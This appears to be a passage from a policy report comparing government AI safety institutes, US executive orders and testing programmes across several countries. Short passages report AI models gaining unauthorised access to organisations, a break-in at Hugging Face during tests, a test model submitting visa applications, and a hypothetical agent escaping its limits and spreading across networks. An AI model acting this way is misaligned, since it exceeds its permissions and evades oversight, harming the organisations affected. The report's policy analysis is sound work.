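Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The rule was the order's strongest demand on developers, but it only required them to report, so a company could still release a model whatever its tests had found.

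In the same week, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre now called CAISI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

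Biden's order also called for a memorandum on national security, which the White House (2024) issued that October with a classified annex. In the public text, Biden made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The institute also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with cyber attacks. The Energy Department had the same deadline to do so for nuclear and radiological risks.

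The plan's weakness was that its deadlines fell after Biden left office. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, so the 120 days ran out on 21 February 2025 and the 180 days on 22 April. The institute acted before its deadline and, with Britain's AISI, published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

Biden's officials also came closer than Britain's to reviewing the state's own actions. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to find every AI system they used that could affect people's safety or rights, assess its likely effects and test it in realistic conditions. An agency that could not do this by 1 December had to stop using the system, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. But the rule covered only the use of AI, so an agency that funded AI research or built a supercomputer did not have to consider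 how doing so would affect the chance of a catastrophe.

### Over 250 hires and more than 100 tasks

In a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, the White House reported that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks, all on schedule, and had hired over 250 AI practitioners. The hiring drive had its own White House task force, and agencies could use faster procedures than in normal federal recruitment.

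Both figures need some care because the White House was counting its own successes less than a week before a presidential election. An agency could also complete a task by delivering a document, and the deadlines ensured that the document arrived but not that it was good enough to use. The infrastructure agencies, for example, delivered their risk assessments, but Congress's auditor found gaps in them.

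The hiring figure is a poor measure of expertise in catastrophic risk, because an "AI practitioner" could be someone building a tool to sort benefit claims. The 250 were also spread across a civilian workforce of more than two million. AISI had far fewer technical staff, but they all worked in one body and mostly on frontier models. Still, the American drive showed that a government could hire hundreds of specialists within a year when the president wanted them.

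### What survived the revocation

Three days after cancelling Biden's order, Trump signed his own. He told officials to end measures taken under the old policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The reporting rule for large models was easy to end because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but never finalized it.

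Trump did not formally replace the national security memorandum until June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but it remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing.

Trump's order of January 2025, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They published it a day late, on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan presented AI as a race for global dominance, but it also recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and agencies that understand weapons and cyber attacks. It recommended that agencies give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers so that the government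 could keep producing good evaluations.

Evaluation and recruitment were also central to Biden's mandates, so both administrations agreed that the state needed people able to test models, although they disagreed about regulation. Unlike Biden's mandates, the plan consists of "recommended policy actions" without deadlines. The White House's science office wrote the plan and oversees its implementation.

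Congress gave more exact instructions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast where advanced AI is heading, including artificial general intelligence, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt such systems, oversee them and reduce their risks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

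The committee has to consider a department's own plans and their dangers together, which comes closer to the question in Britain's summary table than any of the presidents' orders do. But it covers only one department, which also wants to use the technology. A House amendment of June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require wargames on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis, and plans for the government's response.

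### June 2026: cyber tests go to the security agencies

By spring 2026 AI models had become good enough at hacking that the White House wanted to see them before release. It considered licensing the most powerful ones, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 2 June, Trump instead chose a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

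Under the executive order, security officials first develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

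Trump gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI. This choice had some justification, because the NSA has classified knowledge of real attacks that a civilian centre lacks. But the benchmarks cover only cyber attacks, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that evaded its developer's control, would not become a covered frontier model on those grounds.

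The Congressional Research Service points out that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. The Commerce Department's order of the same month, which led Anthropic to disable two models, gave developers a reason to hesitate before showing the government an unreleased model, since officials might use what they learn for other purposes.

Three days after the cyber order, Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main purpose is to get advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and to plan a secure test range. Each agency head must review the agency's guidance on AI every year. In this review of the state's own conduct,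 officials would check whether their rules fit a policy of rapid adoption, without examining whether rapid adoption makes a catastrophe more likely.

### September and October 2026: a new word, a pledge and a task force

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The order applies the term to everything American law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), so it now covers spam filters. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. A new definition could matter a good deal if later laws on dangerous models use it, but the order itself did not add to the government's ability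 to test AI.

On the same day, leaders of AI companies signed an accord with Trump that was separate from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". In November, the Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

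Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is supposed to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

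The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which companies give early warning of hacks, breaches and failed safeguards. The Force's leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but had not discussed any new rules for punishing it. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

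The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Those subjects match the main routes to catastrophe fairly well and are broader than June's cyber benchmarks. As Stan describes them, they concern what models and companies might do. The government's own funding, purchases and export rules are not a separate subject, so the advisers could finish the report without examining them.

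### The testing centre's year

While the White House issued these instructions, the government's civilian testing centre had three successive heads. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, to lead it, and removed him four days into the job. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has published proof of the motive.

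Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, though in April the department had announced Fall as CAISI's "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the post was still empty in November.

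The centre's public reports stopped during the summer. In late July it still published a joint assessment with AISI, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. By 13 August Khanna had written to Lutnick to ask why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own action plan. The letter also cites press reports that the centre had been blocked from publishing model assessments and that it had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies.

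After the September order the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in under three years. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

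In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Within two weeks Trump had replaced Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director and half of the new management, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Davies needs the Senate's approval, so Clayton is to run the cyber office in the meantime, in addition to the intelligence agencies and the Force (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

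CAISSI's specialists kept working through all this. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre under an agreement of February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Models answered about half correctly, and the best model about 67%. Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. It withheld the data so that developers could not train models on the answers. The project shows that a small centre can produce useful tests with a partner, but it took 20 months to cover one subject, and the company rather than the centre published the results.

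### Lost independence or more influence

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Critics of its tie to the White House worry that officials there could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions. Others think closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

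The second view deserves more weight than it may seem to. Asia Society complained that the people in the American system who understood testing lacked authority. In June, Trump designed a testing scheme that did not mention the centre. Staff who sit near the president's advisers may be harder to overlook next time, and their reports can only help prevent harm if decision-makers read them.

So far, however, there is more evidence of the loss than of the gain. The centre stopped publishing after White House officials began helping to manage it. The timing does not prove that they ordered it to stop, and some results may have become too sensitive to release as models grew more dangerous. But the centre's budget has not risen, and it still has no permanent director who could object to a bad decision.

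Britain's arrangement suggests that the centre can have both influence and independence. AISI's chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister, and AISI still publishes its own analysis. The American tie is risky because it is informal. If a test result is not published, Congress cannot easily tell whether Raman, Lutnick or someone in the White House withheld it. A written agreement on who may delay a report, and for how long, would protect the centre's independence without reducing its influence.

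### The six questions and the American mandates

The table puts the six questions from Britain's 2021 strategy to the main American instructions.

| Question | Order 14110 (2023) | Security memorandum (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | A named official for most tasks | Named agencies | Named agencies for most actions | Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security |
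| By when? | Mostly within a year | Mostly 120 to 270 days | No dates | Mostly 30 or 60 days |
| By what method? | Guidelines for NIST to write | Classified and unclassified tests for each type of threat | Left mainly to CAISI and its partners | Classified cyber benchmarks |
| With what money? | Existing budgets | Existing budgets | Existing budgets | Existing budgets |
| What will the public see? | Guidelines and some reports | Guidance for developers | Some evaluations, "as appropriate" | Very little |
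| Who must act on a bad test result? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

American presidents have answered the first two questions much better than British ministers did in 2021. Funding is a problem in every case because only Congress can provide it. For example, Trump told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it.

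The Super Intelligence Force could do better than any of the four on the last question, because the officials who commissioned the risk report run large parts of the government and can act on it themselves, though they are not required to.

The six questions also do not cover how easily a mandate can end, the weakness that did the most damage in Washington. Biden's order assigned responsibilities, set deadlines and began a hiring drive, but none of this protected it from a change of president. The Pentagon's steering committee is safer because Congress wrote it into law, so Trump cannot abolish it by executive order. The law does not, however, ensure that officials do the work well.

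### The bill to put the centre into law

CAISI has no such protection. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre by statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have exceeded AISI's budget. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. A proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre may hire was also withdrawn.

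The bill had evidently not become law by November, when the centre was operating under the name that followed Trump's order and not the bill's name for it, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. One difficulty may be that Obernolte has also drafted a wider package with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, that would combine the centre with limits on state AI laws. Unanimous support for a testing centre might not carry over to a measure that stops states from regulating.

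The idea has support among Democrats and on the right. The America First Policy Institute, which backs Trump's AI policy, wants Congress to authorise the centre partly to protect its mission from political turnover. It had future Democratic administrations in mind, but the events of 2026 support the same argument. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million each year. It provided no more than $10 million for fiscal 2026.

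### Emergency reserves of outside experts

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien and colleagues and published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that even a larger centre would be too small for a serious emergency. If criminals stole a frontier model, or an AI agent escaped its limits and spread across networks, officials might need dozens of specialists within days, including people who understand that type of model, can trace its activity or know the systems under attack.

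The institute gives several reasons why permanent staff alone could not meet this need, the most obvious being cost. Federal law capped ordinary salaries at $195,200 in 2025, while the America First Policy Institute put median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. If Congress lifted the cap and the government hired 200 specialists at $500,000 each, their salaries alone would come to $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. Most of them would have no emergency to handle in a normal month.

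Higher pay would not stop permanent staff from falling behind the newest models. A permanent team also has a fixed mix of skills, and the next crisis might involve biology, hospital networks or military software. The institute still wants more permanent capacity, but it argues that no affordable number of employees would include the right experts for every emergency.

Existing ways to borrow people are too slow or too narrow, as the institute found when it examined three of them:

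| Hiring route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home organisation can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No sharing of costs |

All three routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many of the necessary clearances are open only to American citizens, but a large share of the country's AI experts are not citizens.

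The institute's main proposal is the reserve corps of experts with security clearance, who would train together in regular exercises. In a crisis they would become temporary federal employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. As a cheaper first step, each agency would list its current AI security experts and their clearances, much like the stocktake that Britain promised in 2021.

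The America First Policy Institute has a rival design that builds on the US Tech Force, a federal programme announced in December 2025. The Tech Force places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years, and it drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The institute would add a part-time reserve whose members keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, starting with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. The reserve might attract more money because it would help agencies adopt AI as well as respond to emergencies, but reservists who use up their days on adoption work may have none left for a crisis later in the year.

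Trump adopted the general idea in his June memorandum. He gave the federal personnel office 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The wording is weak because officials could comply by holding a planning meeting. Trump also did not provide money for the reserve or specify how many experts it should have.

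Such a reserve would also face a conflict of interest that is hard to remove. The most useful expert on an escaped OpenAI model probably works at OpenAI and owns shares in it. Federal rules may require officials to sell such shares, which few people would do for a few weeks' service. The company may also want to keep its best staff during the same emergency. The government could waive the rules and let reservists explain how a model works while permanent officials decide what to do about the company.

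## 2024 to 2026: how other governments organise the same work

Few governments can copy Britain's institute, which recruited early and gained access to unreleased models before most countries had staff who could request it. In April 2026 Japanese officials compared other governments' approaches in 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper on strengthening Japan's own AI safety institute. They grouped Britain with the United States, because both governments test models themselves, and the European Union with France, because both rely on law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea formed a third group that works through researchers and open-source tools. The officials wanted to combine the best of all three approaches, but admitted that Japan's institute could not yet evaluate a model.

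### The European Union: strong powers and 36 evaluators

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. According to the Commission's guidance, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

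The Office and the Commission have powers that AISI lacks. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order the developer to fix a problem (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It normally starts with the documents and turns to the model if they leave important questions open. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", a spokesman said on 11 September, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

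Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and used its formal powers, whereas an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation could only have asked again.

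Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, which both happened during the companies' own tests. A law that did not cover such tests would miss some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. The Office also needs to learn of incidents in time to act. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

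The Office has few technical staff for such wide powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Tech Policy Press) cites a Commission official's count of 145 staff in six teams and an outside expert's estimate that about 35 work on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the evaluation unit. Before the powers took effect, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Agence Europe) counted 40 people working on AI safety. The definitions differ, but each count is roughly a quarter of the Office's staff and less than half the size of AISI's technical staff.

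A regulator may need fewer testers than AISI does, because the law makes developers produce the evidence at their own expense. But its staff still have to judge whether that evidence is sound. With about 36 people, the Office can probably challenge the paperwork of the few companies that build the most capable models, but it is unlikely to be able to run its own tests on each of their releases as well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, reached a similar view, judged the projected budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

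The Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) explains. The panel formally dates from August 2025, but the Commission appointed its 60 members only in June 2026, according to Foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The EU's cyber security agency also helps the Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos.

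### Japan: a coordinator that could not test

Japan opened its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024. Its secretariat sits inside IPA, a government technology agency, and 12 ministries and five research and technology bodies take part in its work (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. This design is cheap and quick to set up. It should also let the institute draw on scientists it could not afford to hire and reach nearly every ministry that might use or regulate AI.

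After two years, Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build its own tests. The institute had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies. It mainly produced guides for companies, and it did not check models for hidden "backdoors" or deliberate malfunctions. The national laboratories knew a good deal about AI safety, but J-AISI had not become their "command tower" and only used what they produced. For instance, one laboratory made a Japanese-language dataset for improving model safety, which J-AISI then gave to other countries under its own name.

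The officials blamed a shortage of staff and money. That explains a lot, since the institute had received only ¥380 million in an earlier supplementary budget. J-AISI's design as a coordinator probably contributed as well. It could ask a laboratory to test a model the following week, but it could not order the laboratory, which had its own director, budget and research plan, to put the test first.

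In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, like Britain's. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, or about £44 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office paper. Growth under the roadmap would be slower, with 60 staff in the fiscal year to March 2027 and 100 two years later. Officials also asked ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years. Only three of them would work on security, while five would write guidelines and standards for fields such as health care and robotics. This suggests that the institute may grow considerably before it can test for catastrophic risks.

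In October 2025 J-AISI signed an agreement with the frontier developer Anthropic to share information on evaluation and develop tests. As the Cabinet Office describes it, the agreement does not promise access to unreleased models. The governing party wants developers to bring new models to the institute before release, but J-AISI will have to persuade them, because it "does not issue fines or approvals", according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

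Japan's government may soon stop relying on persuasion to regulate AI. Its 2025 AI law lets officials investigate, guide and advise, but sets no penalties. On 11 November 2026, officials showed a working group a draft of stronger rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Providers of AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the state. The government could recommend further measures and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover other systems and other risks.

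Members of the group had already found a gap in the present law at their first meeting. The law lets officials analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, but it is unclear whether they can demand a report when harm is only possible. A power that begins only after the harm is of little use against a catastrophe. Members also warned that Japanese companies would bear most of the burden if the state could not enforce the rules abroad, and asked what to do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. The officials have yet to decide how to measure performance. A threshold based on computing power, as in the EU, may become outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Some members therefore wanted tests of what models can do, which would give J-AISI's future evaluators an important job.

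France and Canada also work through existing bodies. France's institute, INESIA, announced in January 2025, links organisations such as the national cyber security agency and Inria, a computing research institute, without forming a new legal entity. Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and much of the research goes through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council. In July 2025 the Canadian and British institutes announced a fund worth about ¥3 billion for alignment research.

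### South Korea: six evaluators inside a large laboratory

In November 2024, South Korea's government placed its AI safety institute within ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications laboratory. At the launch, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it was not a regulator and would help Korean companies expand abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The institute planned to grow from eight staff to about 30.

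A large laboratory can give a new institute engineers, computers and a research culture from the first day. But its managers also have other programmes to run, and the newspaper already noted a shortage of people for international work. In October 2025 Kim expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026 to expand testing, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). By September 2026 the institute had only six people who carried out technical evaluations, compared with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Britain's 200 include policy and operations staff, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the Korean team is still much smaller than AISI's technical staff alone. The Korean institute's budget and computing power were also well below those of Britain, the United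 States and Japan.

MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) reports that the government budgeted 9.9 trillion won, about $6.7 billion, for AI projects in 2026. But with six evaluators, it put little of its effort into finding out what frontier models could do.

The institute has firmer legal protection than the American testing centre, because South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has an article on it. Under the Act, the institute researches and analyses safety risks, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argued that the computing power used in training predicts risk poorly, and urged the legislature to go further and authorise the institute to test systems already in use, monitor failures and publish the results.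 Testing systems already in use is sensible work for a small team, because it can examine systems that Koreans depend on without waiting for a foreign company to share an unreleased model.

The institute also does some horizon scanning, which Britain promised in 2021 and was slow to deliver. Every three months it analyses how terms in news reports connect to one another, and experts use the results to write scenarios. In the fifth edition, Korea AISI's *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), the most central term was "AI safety institute", followed by Anthropic. The institute cautions that the ranking partly reflects which news it monitors. A small team can repeat this analysis regularly, but it measures media attention, so it will miss a dangerous ability that no journalist has noticed.

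### China: several institutions and no single institute

China has no single counterpart to AISI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents Chinese institutions abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. No combined figure for their staff or budgets can be found, and a total would be a poor measure of safety work because most of their researchers work on other subjects.

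Authority over chatbot releases in China lies with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Developers must register public chatbots with it after a security assessment, which gives Chinese officials a power over releases that AISI lacks. Japan's Cabinet Office classifies China's approach as "state management". The assessments mostly cover what a chatbot may say, including about politics, so a model that could help somebody attack a power grid could still pass. Asia Society found that expertise is separated from authority in China, as it is in the United States. Several competing laboratories may notice more dangers than one institute would, but somebody with power over releases still has to listen to them.

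China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. In July 2025 the government published a 13-point plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. In August it issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets up to 2035 for spreading AI throughout the economy and society.

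### Testing together

The United States initiated the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the members have refocused on the science of testing.

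In their second joint exercise, in early 2025, the members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led, and every other member except the United States took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. Another AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

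The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. The AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. A government that relied on English tests with automatic scoring could therefore have overestimated how safe a model was for its citizens. The testers concluded that translations have to fit the local culture and that reviewers need clearer instructions.

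The exercise was useful to Kenya because it produced evidence in Kiswahili, a language that American developers have less reason to test thoroughly. Australia had no AI safety institute at the time, but it could take part by drawing on Data61, part of its national science agency. Neither country had to design the whole exercise or recruit specialists in ten languages. But both models were already public, so the two countries learned nothing about the unreleased models that worried AISI most.

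The third exercise, published in July 2025, was closer to catastrophic risk. It tested agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), a year before it could require access to any model. The members mainly compared methods rather than ranking models. In July 2026 they published their first document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute.

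Two-country work can cover more sensitive subjects. In January 2026 the US State Department brought 11 American representatives to South Korea's institute for four days of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also visited the country's defence research agency, according to Korea AISI. In October the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). An institute with six evaluators gains a lot from such meetings, because one visiting specialist may know a subject that nobody on its staff has studied.

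### Borrowing expertise or building it

Countries have reason to pool this work because little of it is specific to any one of them. A test of whether a model can find software flaws gives much the same result in Seoul as in London, so if ten countries each write their own, they waste most of the effort. Britain's offer to share its expertise with G20 members would help countries outside the network avoid this waste too.

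Access to models is much harder to share than methods. When AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026, any country that relied on its findings would have gone without them too. Partners may also have their own aims. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American centre, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a national agency, but a smaller state should not assume that its partners will share everything they know, particularly about models made by their own companies.

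Some questions are also purely local. Foreign testers are unlikely to know which old software a Korean water company uses, or to have permission to inspect it. A finding from abroad is no use unless somebody in Korea can explain to a minister what it means for that company.

Most countries would probably do best to borrow tests and build a small permanent team that can repeat them, add local ones and question the results. Japan's experience suggests that this team must employ its own evaluators, because a coordinating body without them may end up only publishing guides. The team also needs a legal way to get access to the models. A small country acting alone may have little power to demand access, since a developer could leave its market. The EU can make the same demand on behalf of 27 countries, which is a good reason to pool legal power as well as expertise.

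### Catastrophic risk and the state's own actions

The four governments differ less in how they treat their own part in the risk than in how they treat developers.

| | Staff | Money | Power over developers | Who examines catastrophic risk? | Does this cover the state's own actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 145, of whom about 36 evaluate models | Not given | Access, corrective orders, fines and recalls | Developers must; the AI Office checks | No |
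| Japan | 31 in April 2026 | ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget | Guidance and advice; stronger law in draft | J-AISI is to test frontier models for threats to national security | In part, through voluntary reviews of AI rules |
| South Korea | Six technical evaluators | Not given | None for the institute | The institute analyses safety risks | No known order |
| China | Spread over several institutions | Not given | Registration and security assessment of public chatbots | Several institutions, under a national framework | No known order |

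The EU's AI Act places the duty to assess systemic risk on companies. It also requires public bodies to consider the fundamental rights of the people affected, such as applicants for a benefit, before using certain high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed the rules for such systems until December 2027. Even then, the Commission will still not have to assess whether its own plans for AI computing centres make a catastrophe more likely.

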